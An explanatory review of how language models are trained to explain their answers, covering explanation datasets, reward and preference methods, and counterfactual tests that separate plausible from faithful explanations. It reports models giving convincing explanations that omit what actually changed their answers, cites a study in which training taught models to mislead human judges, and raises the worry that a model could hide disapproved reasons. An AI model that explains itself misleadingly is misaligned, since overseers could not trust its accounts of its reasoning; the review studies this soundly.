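# Training AI models to explain: human feedback, ground-truth explanations and reward signals

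## What it means to train a model to explain, and why the training needs a signal

Language models can give reasons for their answers. Training a model to explain means adjusting it so that those reasons get better, which requires a signal that marks one explanation as better than another. Researchers have tried using explanations that people wrote, people's judgments of a model's explanations, and measurements of the model's own behaviour. Each signal rewards something slightly different, and the differences matter even for very simple examples.

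*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human explanations, includes an example from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset in which people explain the labels on pairs of sentences. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In this example, the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard." The label is contradiction, and the human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

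Camburu and colleagues showed their annotators both sentences and the label, and asked why the label held. The annotator's remark about tracks and yards would be just as good if no computer had ever processed the pair. If a model also outputs "contradiction", the remark explains why that label is right but not why the model produced it.

A model can get many of these labels right without doing the task, so the gap is wider than it looks. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network given only the hypothesis picks the right label 67% of the time, while guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time. This is possible because the people who wrote the hypotheses used certain words mostly for one label. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. Camburu and colleagues then trained their own hypothesis-only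 network, which labeled 66 of the first hundred test items correctly. When they trained the same kind of network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, only about 7 in a hundred were correct. So the right label is fairly easy to get, and a network that never received the premise cannot have used the track to label the race dog.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took both terms from earlier work and argued for keeping them strictly separate.

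A model might learn to output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "yard", but print the annotator's sentence about race tracks as its explanation. That explanation is plausible and true of the world, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation would be "the second sentence contains the word 'yard'", though readers would find that a silly reason. Another model might actually compare the two places and print the same sentence about race tracks, which would then be both plausible and faithful. Because both models print the same text, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the explanation is faithful.

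An explanation can also be faithful without being correct. Camburu, in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the task. A model might label the race-dog pair neutral because some owners have a track at home (the annotator's own "usually" allows for this). If that reasoning produced the label, an explanation that reports it is faithful, even though the dataset counts the label as a mistake. People often want explanations when a model has gone wrong, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg object to grading faithfulness against the correct labels.

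To show why the distinction matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting, because a poor explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

People have this problem too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), a position paper about using language models to explain human choices, cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had covertly manipulated. Wang argues that a fluent rationale is good evidence that a system can write rationales but poor evidence that it has identified what led to the decision. The same reasoning applies when models explain their own decisions.

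Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This complicates training on human feedback. For similar reasons, nobody can supply faithful explanations as training examples. The argument seems right about people who only read what a model writes, but less clearly right about people who run experiments on the model. Much of the later research depends on that difference.

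They also argue for assessing how faithful an explanation is, for a particular model and particular inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened inside the network, so some input will always expose a mismatch.

### Why scoring the answers is not enough

Could a developer skip all this, train the model to answer well and trust the explanations to follow? The arithmetic of training suggests not. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to label and explain at once, they minimised a sum of two terms:

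total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the labels count. They chose 0.6. If α is 1, the explanation term drops out. Two models that assign identical probabilities to the labels on every item then have equal losses, even if one writes the annotator's sentence and the other writes "dogs are mammals". Training moves a model only in directions that lower the loss, so nothing in it favours the better explanation. The explanations may still change, since the same parameters help produce both outputs, but only as a side effect and in no particular direction.

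The network that also wrote explanations labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly on average, and the same architecture without explanations labelled 84.01% correctly. The difference is too small to tell from label accuracy alone which network had learned to explain.

When the explanation comes before the answer and the answer depends on it, scoring the answer has some effect on which explanations the model learns to write, because some lead to right answers more often than others. But two explanations that lead to the same answer still earn the same score, even if one is more accurate.

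In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a nearly direct test. Their model, already trained to imitate human answers and arguments, read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In one experiment, they then rewarded the model only when its answer was correct, and had people evaluate its output on 160 questions picked at random from the study's original 250. The answers improved, but the arguments were generally unconvincing and pushed readers towards the "unsure" option. Wen and colleagues attributed this to rewarding only the answers. Readers' reactions measure plausibility, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affected the arguments' faithfulness.

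In practice, developers start from a pretrained model rather than a blank network, which weakens the argument. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, which includes many examples of people giving reasons. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) put ten worked examples in the prompt and got coherent explanations from models that had only been pretrained. Models trained further to follow instructions needed no example explanations. Training only on answers therefore leaves explanations roughly as they were after pretraining, which is close to how a person would explain the answer. But Siegel and colleagues note that if models and people solve a task in different ways, imitating human explanations may reveal little about how the model solved it. Pretraining makes explanations plausible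 but doesn't necessarily make them faithful.

### How a signal changes a model

The simplest way to use a signal is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. For the race-dog item, the target would be the annotator's sentence, and training would raise the probability the model gives to each successive word. This method requires somebody to write the targets.

It is often easier to recognise a good explanation than to write one. Developers can therefore collect people's preferences between pairs of outputs and train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would score a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes how the reward model then takes people's place. In reinforcement learning the main model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring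 texts more likely. The general objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance (a KL divergence) grows as the probabilities the model assigns to texts move away from those it assigned before this stage of training. The larger β is, the less the model can move away from those earlier probabilities to increase the reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Lambert describes it as a guard against over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps rising after it has stopped tracking quality.

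A reward needs something to compare it with, since a score of 0.6 might be good for a hard question and bad for an easy one. Some older methods trained yet another network to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, in which the model writes several outputs for the same input and training compares each with the group's average. As *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, the advantage of an output is its own reward minus the group's mean reward. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. (The full version also rescales the rewards within the group and keeps the penalty for drift.)

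Suppose the model writes four explanations for the race-dog pair and they score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the first explanation has an advantage of +0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. If the reward instead depends only on the label, and all four outputs have the right label, then each scores 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is zero. Under this answer-only scoring, the best explanation in the group gains nothing over the worst.

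Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes sampling pairs of outputs for each prompt, having people mark which they prefer, and then training the model directly on those pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the preferred output the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The starting model is again the reference point, and β again controls how close the trained model stays to it.

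These methods train the model on whatever scores or pairs they are given. If they are given the annotator's sentence, or readers' preferences between two explanations of the race-dog label, they will push the model towards explanations that people find convincing. Pushing it towards faithful explanations requires a score that depends on what the model did.

### The counterfactual test

The process behind a model's answer is usually unknown, so researchers commonly compute such a score indirectly, by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes. They call the altered copy a counterfactual input.

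*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story. Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model is asked whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. It picks "to be helpful" and explains that staying late is generous. Nobody knows what drove that choice, but the test doesn't require knowing. The experimenter inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and asks again in a fresh session. Suppose the model now picks "to take credit". The added word is the only difference between the inputs, so it must have changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it, for example by saying that working in secret fits better with wanting the credit. If the model instead repeats that staying late is generous, its explanation doesn't reflect what produced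 the new answer.

The idea goes back to *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), in which Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues searched for words that change a model's answer when inserted into the input but go unmentioned in its explanation. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers neutral, since not all men are tall. When "blue" is inserted before "suit", the model answers contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black, but its explanation is "A man is not a tall person" and doesn't mention the colour. Depending on the model, they found such insertions for up to 37% of e-SNLI test items and up to 59% of items in a set of commonsense questions. These were small models trained on human-written explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg had said that such training doesn't guarantee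 faithfulness.

A model's explanation can omit a word that changed its answer, even one that a person wouldn't suspect. Siegel and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter model a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether the man is outdoors. The model assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral". When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model assigned 93.8% to "entailment". Its explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, looks sound to a reader but doesn't mention "greyish".

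A model can always pass the original test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the explanation will then mention the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore score a model over many insertions, by the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model gets no credit under this score for always mentioning the inserted word or for never mentioning it. Cheah and colleagues turn the agreement between the same two facts into a training reward.

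Even so, a pass proves less than a failure. The test covers only the inserted word, not why the model first thought Jordan was being helpful. The word may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model give more weight to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that an explanation should still point to the word, because inserting it changed the answer. A program that searches for the exact word can also miss a paraphrase of it in the explanation.

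The test also changes what can serve as an answer key. The annotator's sentence about race tracks can be a reference for any model that labels the pair, but the story about Jordan has no such reference, because "secretly" may change one model's answer but not another's. Cheah and colleagues conclude that faithfulness has no fixed ground truth that researchers could establish once and reuse across models. Researchers would have to measure it separately for each model and, strictly speaking, again as training changes the model.

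There is some evidence that faithfulness improves with model size, without any dedicated signal. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger models within a family were more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured instead whether an edit that the model proposes as an explanation changes its answer, and found a gain of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Waiting for bigger models may still not be enough. Siegel and colleagues caution that their tasks were everyday common-sense questions, where an accurate model's real reason is probably also one that people would find convincing, so plausibility and faithfulness seldom differ. They worry about the cases where the two do differ, such as demographic bias or deception, because a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people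 would disapprove of its reason.

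## Explanations written by people as training targets

Supervised fine-tuning needs target texts, and for years researchers asked people to write them. Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of explanations in 2021 and found that human annotators had produced more than 90% of them. Most of the annotators were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The rest were students, domain experts and the researchers themselves.

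### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović sort these explanations by form. Highlights are the parts of the input that an annotator marks as the reason for the label, such as "track" and "yard" in the race-dog pair. Depending on the dataset, annotators mark words, sentences or whole paragraphs. A free-text explanation is usually a sentence or two in the annotator's own words, and it can add facts that aren't in the input, such as that yards don't usually contain race tracks.

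Structured explanations are also written in ordinary language, but the annotators follow rules. For *COPA-SSE* (2022), a set of explanations for commonsense questions, crowdworkers chose a relation from a list and typed the two things it connects. In other datasets, each explanation is a chain of facts. The average chain in WorldTree, which covers school science questions, has 6.3 facts.

Free-text explanations are the easiest kind to ask for and the hardest to check. Camburu and colleagues took several steps to control quality in e-SNLI, which has about 569,000 sentence pairs and is by far the largest of the well-known free-text sets. Annotators first highlighted the words that mattered and then had to use at least half of them in a sentence. The web page rejected copies of the premise or hypothesis. The researchers also filtered out explanations close to any of 56 empty templates (such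 as "Just because" followed by the premise, "doesn't mean", and the hypothesis) and replaced these, 11% of the total, with new ones. In a sample of 1,000 graded by hand, the error rate was still 9.62%, and it was about twice as high for entailments. An entailed hypothesis often nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves an annotator with little to say beyond repeating it.

CoS-E had fewer checks. Rajani, McCann and colleagues built it for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) by showing crowdworkers multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked and asking why each answer was the most appropriate. The first version has explanations for 8,560 questions and the second for 10,962. One question in the second version describes a girl who thinks nobody should kiss boys and asks what she thinks boys have. The answer is "cooties" and the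 explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Another explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys", appears 529 times. Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single annotator copied and pasted it.

ECQA (2021) covers the same 10,962 questions with better explanations. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) describes them as contrastive, meaning they also address why the other options are wrong. They are also much longer. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), Yao, Sen and colleagues counted about 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) per explanation in ECQA and 9 in the second version of CoS-E. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), a study of crowdsourced and GPT-3 explanations, prints the explanations from both datasets for a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The CoS-E explanation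 is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". The ECQA explanation is "A cat can meow but cannot see the king", which refers to one of the wrong options, seeing the king.

### What makes a highlight a good one

Researchers have also had to define what makes a good highlight, even though highlights look simpler. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) required a highlight to be compact (short and coherent) and sufficient (the marked words alone lead to the same prediction as the full text). *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) added that a highlight should be comprehensive, containing all the evidence for the prediction, so that the remaining words no longer support it.

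Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference between sufficient and comprehensive explanations with a film review. The reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds, "I'm not going to waste any more words on it." Marking only "extraordinarily horrendous" is compact and sufficient, since that phrase is enough to show that the review is negative. A comprehensive explanation would also include the second remark, because it shows this too.

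Wiegreffe and Marasović don't think the shorter highlight is wrong. They treat comprehensiveness as a property that makes faithfulness easier to test. If a review contains the word "great" twice and the highlight covers only one of them, the model may have relied on the other, and the test can't show whether it did.

The words people mark also depend on their instructions. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) compares the instructions behind several datasets. For a 2007 dataset of film reviews, annotators highlighted "the most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it if the review was negative. For a 2020 dataset, annotators had to label the sentiment of each text and mark "ALL words" that reflect it. In the review above, an annotator following the first instruction could reasonably mark only "horrendous", while one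 following the second should also include the remark about wasting words. A model trained on the first dataset would therefore seem to miss evidence if scored against the second, even though it had learned to mark what its annotators marked.

Tan also notes that a review often contains both praise and complaint, with one outweighing the other, yet researchers usually ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label. These highlights don't show how the annotator weighed the praise against the complaint, which may be most of the reason for the label.

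For some labels, annotators have no words to highlight because the evidence is something missing from the text. A sentence pair is neutral because the premise leaves something open, and a comment is free of personal attacks because it doesn't contain any. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise against collecting highlights for labels like these.

### The training loss, and whether to explain first

When the target is free text, training minimises the following loss:

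explanation loss = − Σ log P(word *t* | input, words 1 to *t* − 1)

P is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's next word, given the input and the annotator's earlier words. If the model gives each of the nine words in "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" a probability of 0.5, each word adds 0.69 to the loss, for a total of 6.2. A label with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69. Because explanations are longer than labels, their loss tends to make up most of the total, which is why Camburu and colleagues needed the weight α when they added the two losses.

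The loss depends on the annotator's exact words. "People don't keep race tracks at home" makes the same point, but a model that favours this wording gets a high loss on the example. From thousands of such targets, a model can reliably learn only what the annotators have in common, including their habits. Despite the filtering, e-SNLI explanations largely follow 28 templates that differ by label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Wiegreffe and Marasović don't see this as a flaw in itself, since the task naturally leads to such sentences.

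A developer must also decide whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Camburu and colleagues tried both. Their first network chose a label and then explained it. It labelled 80 of the first 100 test items correctly, and 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. They then used one network to write an explanation from the two sentences and another to choose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.59%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. In a version with attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different input words as it writes, that share was 64.27% and label accuracy was 81.71%.

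Not all of that gain comes from explaining first. The researchers had selected the first network for its label accuracy and the others for how well they predicted the human explanations, and the best result also needed an attention mechanism. In the paired design, the second network reads only the explanation, so the label must depend on it. Camburu and colleagues argued that this makes a correct label more likely to be correct for the right reason. But an explanation can also reveal the label through its phrasing. A network that read only the human explanations picked the right label 96.83% of the time. The explaining network could therefore choose "contradiction" for a bad reason and write a sentence in the style of a contradiction, and the second network could recover the label from that style.

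Rajani and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CoS-E with GPT, an early language model. In the setting they called reasoning, GPT wrote an explanation before the answer was given, and its prompt was the question and the options followed by "commonsense says". In the setting they called rationalisation, GPT wrote the explanation afterwards, and they added the answer and the word "because" to the prompt. A separate model, BERT, then answered the questions. It scored 63.8% on validation questions without explanations, 65.5% with human explanations during training only, and 72.6% with GPT's reasoning explanations during both training and testing.

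It is hard to say how much of this is reasoning. BERT scored 89.8% when it also received the human explanations at test time, and it still scored 84.5% when the researchers removed the question. The annotators knew the answers, and 58% of their explanations in the first version contain the answer. Rajani and colleagues described the test with human explanations as unfair and said it only shows how much an explanation could help.

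### Learning highlights with and without people

For highlights, Lei and colleagues found a way to do without human examples. Their system has two networks. A generator reads a text and selects some of its words, and an encoder predicts the label from the selected words alone. Training adjusts both to make this cost small:

cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks in the selection

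The first term makes the selection sufficient. The other two make it compact by penalising long selections and scattered ones, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. None of the three terms encourages the selection to be comprehensive.

Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For testing, they kept about a thousand reviews in which each sentence was labeled with the aspect it covered. Of the words the system selected to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% fell in sentences about appearance, and the equivalent figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. An attention-based network scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out that this is an easy test, since a generator can find the right sentence just from its topic words.

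These highlights are easier to defend as faithful than most, because the encoder receives only the highlighted words. But the generator receives the whole review, and nothing in the output shows why it selected those words.

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) tested whether human highlights add anything when a system can find sensible ones by itself. They compared two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Both gave every sentence a weight and based the classification on the weighted sentences. One learned its weights from sentences that people had highlighted, while the other learned them from the positive and negative labels alone. Both trained on the same 1,800 reviews, which averaged 32 sentences, about eight of them highlighted.

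The network trained with human highlights classified 90.0% of 200 test reviews correctly and the other network 88.5%, a difference of three reviews. The researchers had picked the best of several training runs for each. For the main comparison, they took the 166 reviews that both networks classified correctly and marked the three sentences each network weighted most heavily. Crowdworkers saw both marked copies side by side and chose the one that better supported the classification, or called them equal. At least two reliable workers had to agree.

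| Which highlights supported the classification better | Share of 166 reviews |
|---|---|
| From the network trained on human highlights | 43.47% |
| From the network trained on labels alone | 20.48% |
| Equal | 36.14% |

In a separate comparison, workers preferred the highlights from the network trained on labels alone to random sentences, 57.23% to 15.66%. But in the examples that Strout and colleagues print, this network tended to pick out plot summary, while the network trained with human highlights picked out opinions. Human highlights taught the network which sentences people regard as reasons, which likely explains why people preferred its highlights. The experiment did not measure faithfulness.

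Strout and colleagues also noticed that, on reviews both networks got wrong, the network trained with human highlights tended to mark sentences supporting the wrong label, whereas the other more often marked sentences supporting the right one. They had too few cases to be sure. If the pattern is real, the network trained with human highlights would be more persuasive than the other when it was wrong.

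Training on human highlights may also reduce a model's bias. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had crowdworkers label 20,148 social media posts and highlight the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They averaged the annotators' highlights for each post and trained the model's attention to match. Models trained this way showed less unintended bias, such as treating a post as toxic because it mentions a frequently attacked group. However, even accurate classifiers did not score well on plausibility or faithfulness.

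### What models learn from now

These experiments used small networks and early language models. In studies from 2025 and 2026, a language model usually writes the rationales, mainly because human ones are slow and expensive to collect. For *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for 18 datasets, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave the writing model the correct label in advance. They collected 252,507 rationales in Chinese, nearly half the size of e-SNLI, and people checked doubtful labels and revised some of the texts. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes the same method with one of Google's Gemini models. For its code-writing problems, a rationale counted only if the accompanying program passed a set of tests.

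Checking only the answer is a weak way to filter rationales, since bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. For misinformation detection, *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) compares a strictly filtered set of rationales with a set nearly three times as large that was filtered only for correct answers. Models trained on the smaller set did significantly better.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, put rationales from different sources into prompts as worked examples, across six benchmarks and four models. Where human rationales existed, those from a separate language model were about as useful. However, the study measured only how much the rationales helped a model answer, and it didn't involve training.

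As with the old rationales, the writer of the new ones knows the answer. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* that this can make a model's predictions much worse. They trained models to predict from a medical history whether a person would develop dementia within five years. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random person who develops dementia above a random person who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 504 combinations of settings, training on the label alone averaged 0.734, while training on a free-form rationale followed by the label averaged 0.604.

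Bad rationales are an unlikely cause of the lower scores, since a clinical expert rated a sample of them highly and similar ones helped when they appeared as examples in a prompt. Su and colleagues then moved the label in front of the same rationales. One model's score rose from 0.738 to 0.814, compared with 0.782 for labels alone, and the other's rose from 0.676 to 0.788, compared with 0.771. Their explanation is that when the rationale comes first, the model trains on rationales whose writer already knew the label, but in use it has to write a rationale without knowing the label and then base its prediction on what it wrote.

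Shi and colleagues also found that rationale-first training did badly on language-understanding tasks. Their smallest model averaged 61.3% with the rationale before the label, 68.1% with the rationale after it and 73.4% when it trained on labels alone, so putting the label first isn't always enough. They attribute the lower scores partly to the imbalance that α was meant to correct, because long rationales outweigh the few words of the label. When they computed the two losses separately and added them, the average rose to 77.0%. However, they cite earlier work in which putting the rationale before the answer helped a lot on mathematics and other tasks that need several steps.

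The label-first result is awkward for anyone who wants explanations rather than accuracy. A model that outputs its label before its explanation can't have used the explanation to choose the label. The explanation might still accurately describe how the model chose, but neither study's training target encourages this.

### Are these texts ground truth?

The objection from the race-dog example applies to every dataset here, because the annotators justify the correct label without seeing the model. The data therefore contain no explanations of mistakes, and a model trained on them gets no practice at explaining its own. Sometimes the annotators may not believe the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend asking them whether they do, because an explanation from someone who doubts the label may be little more than a guess.

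Tan argues that researchers use "explanation" to mean different things. Take the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and two sentences of text that support it. An annotator could explain how the sentences lead to the conclusion by noting that "it" in the second sentence refers to the album and that the date there is the release date. Tan calls this a proximal mechanism. Or the annotator could just point to the two sentences, which is evidence. Evidence doesn't show how it leads to the label, and Tan doubts that it explains anything by itself. A third kind of explanation is a procedure, a rule that someone could follow without understanding it. For example, to decide whether two people are married, an annotator might check for the words "and his wife" between their names. A model trained to produce one kind of explanation hasn't learned to produce the others, so a single score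 for "explanation quality" across datasets that contain different kinds means little.

Tan also doubts that people can always explain the mechanism. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. Similarly, people can label a sentence pair reliably but explain the label badly. In one e-SNLI example that Tan quotes, the explanation only repeats the hypothesis, saying "The men are attending the festival." When labels come from the world rather than from human judgment, such as a message's popularity, annotators may not even be able to predict them.

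Yao and colleagues tested whether human explanations help a model by adding them to the input of models trained without explanations. The accuracy of T5, one of these models, fell from 90.7% to 67.6% on e-SNLI. On a task of identifying which of two sentences defies common sense, it fell from 88.0% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On ECQA it rose from 57.2% to 74.6%. After training with explanations in the input, T5 did better on all five datasets and reached 98.9% on ECQA. When it had to produce the explanations along with the answers, its accuracy on ECQA dropped to 51.3%.

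This is weaker evidence against human explanations than it first appears. Some of the losses may come from an unfamiliar input format, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the many negations in the explanations confused the models. Some of the gains are also suspect, because the annotators knew the answers, and an explanation that merely states the answer would help a model greatly without explaining anything. The results do show that how much an explanation helps a model can differ from how good people think it is. The first version of CoS-E, which other researchers had dismissed as noisy, raised T5 from 69.5% to 87.8% once the model had trained with the explanations.

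Human explanations are best defended as a standard for plausibility, because they show what people accept as a reason even when they don't describe the model's own reasoning. Wiegreffe and Marasović accept human highlights as a standard for plausibility but not for faithfulness, provided the model produces the same type of highlight. If the model highlights all the relevant evidence and the human highlights only enough to support the answer, the comparison penalises the model for being thorough. Researchers still use human texts this way. *MUSE* (2026), a collection of rationales that a language model extracted from scientific papers, reports that a model acting as judge scored their similarity to human rationales at an average of 3.38 out of 5.

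But human explanations are only useful as a standard if there is a reliable way to compare other explanations with them. Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each e-SNLI test item, and compared the third with the first two using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. The third explanations scored 22.51. Explanations from their label-first network scored 22.40 against the same two, almost as high as the human ones. But when the researchers read the network's explanations, only about a third were correct, even on items where the label was right. They decided that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded the explanations by hand.

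## People judging explanations instead of writing them

Grades like the ones Camburu and colleagues gave by hand can also serve as the training signal, and they cost much less to collect than new explanations. For *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues paid crowdworkers 20 cents to accept or reject five explanations, which took 35 to 39 seconds, or under eight seconds per explanation.

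Votes are also easier to check than written explanations. Two people who explain the same label will almost certainly write different sentences, even if neither made a mistake. When several people vote on the same explanation, researchers can see whether they agree, take the majority vote and drop workers whose votes look careless. Votes can also mark an explanation as bad, whereas a dataset of human-written explanations contains only examples to imitate.

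### What each kind of feedback can teach a model

With accept-or-reject votes, people judge each explanation against an absolute standard, so they can reject all of a model's attempts if all of them are bad. But an excellent explanation and a barely acceptable one get the same vote, and a rejection doesn't include a reason.

Rating an explanation on several scales helps show what is wrong with it. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked workers whether an explanation was true and grammatical, whether it added anything new, whether the new material supported the answer and whether there was enough of it. This took about a minute and cost 25 cents per explanation, roughly six times the price of a vote. But training usually needs a single number, so someone has to decide how much weight to give grammar relative to new information. People also use scales differently, so two people who think equally well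 of an explanation may give it different scores.

People can choose between two explanations without a shared scale, and their choices can reveal differences too small to change a vote. Each choice took workers about 30 seconds and cost 12 cents. But an explanation can win even when both are bad, and the choice doesn't show how much better the winner is.

Editing a model's explanation provides more training information than only judging it. The corrected text can be a target for supervised fine-tuning, and the original and corrected versions make a preference pair. Because they differ only where the person changed something, the pair also shows where the fault was. However, editing takes nearly as much effort as writing, and an editor who starts from the model's attempt will probably stay close to it, even if a completely different explanation would be better.

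A written critique describes what is wrong with an explanation but doesn't correct or score it, so another model has to turn the critique into something usable, such as a revised explanation or better grading instructions.

Whichever form they use, people who only read the text are judging its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

### GPT-3 against the crowdworkers

Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted people to judge explanations instead of writing them, so they first needed a model whose explanations were worth judging. They tried GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with about 175 billion parameters, without further training. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 worked examples, followed by a new item and its correct answer, and GPT-3 wrote the explanation.

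Three crowdworkers compared each GPT-3 explanation with the dataset's human-written one and chose the better of the two or called a tie. The comparisons covered 250 questions from CommonsenseQA, the source of both CoS-E and ECQA, and 250 of the sentence pairs that e-SNLI explains. The examples in GPT-3's prompt came from the datasets in the first round and from a set of 115 that the researchers had carefully written themselves in the second.

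| Dataset | Who wrote the examples in the prompt | Preferred GPT-3 | Preferred the human explanation | Tie | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | 44.8% | 20.3% | 34.9% | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 78.9% | 7.2% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | 34.4% | 52.7% | 12.9% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | Researchers | 45.7% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | 24.8% | 63.6% | 11.6% | 0.3 |
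| e-SNLI | Researchers | 40.7% | 49.6% | 9.7% | 0.2 |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Values of 0.2 to 0.5 mean the winner often depended on which workers judged the item.

With better examples, GPT-3's explanations matched ECQA's and came fairly close to e-SNLI's. The choice of examples mattered because GPT-3 copied both their strengths and their faults. When the examples came from CoS-E, it reproduced the misspelled "rivers flow trough valleys". The comparison was a little unfair to ECQA because the workers didn't see the wrong options, so they had less reason to value explanations that rule those options out.

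### A filter trained on votes

Explanations that won comparisons weren't always good. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked three workers to accept or reject each explanation, all three accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% of those for the sentence pairs. GPT-3 had produced these by taking the most probable word at each step. The researchers then generated four more explanations per item with some randomness. These were worse on average, and all three workers accepted only 25.1% and 11.3% of them. But they were varied, and the share of items with at least one unanimously accepted explanation rose to 79.5% for CommonsenseQA and 51.2% for the sentence pairs.

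GPT-3 could therefore often write an acceptable explanation among the five, but the researchers needed a way to select it. For each task, they trained a filter, a much smaller language model, on votes on about 4,500 explanations. Given an item, its correct answer and an explanation, the filter predicted whether people would accept the explanation. It worked like a reward model, except that its scores were used to choose among GPT-3's outputs, not to train GPT-3.

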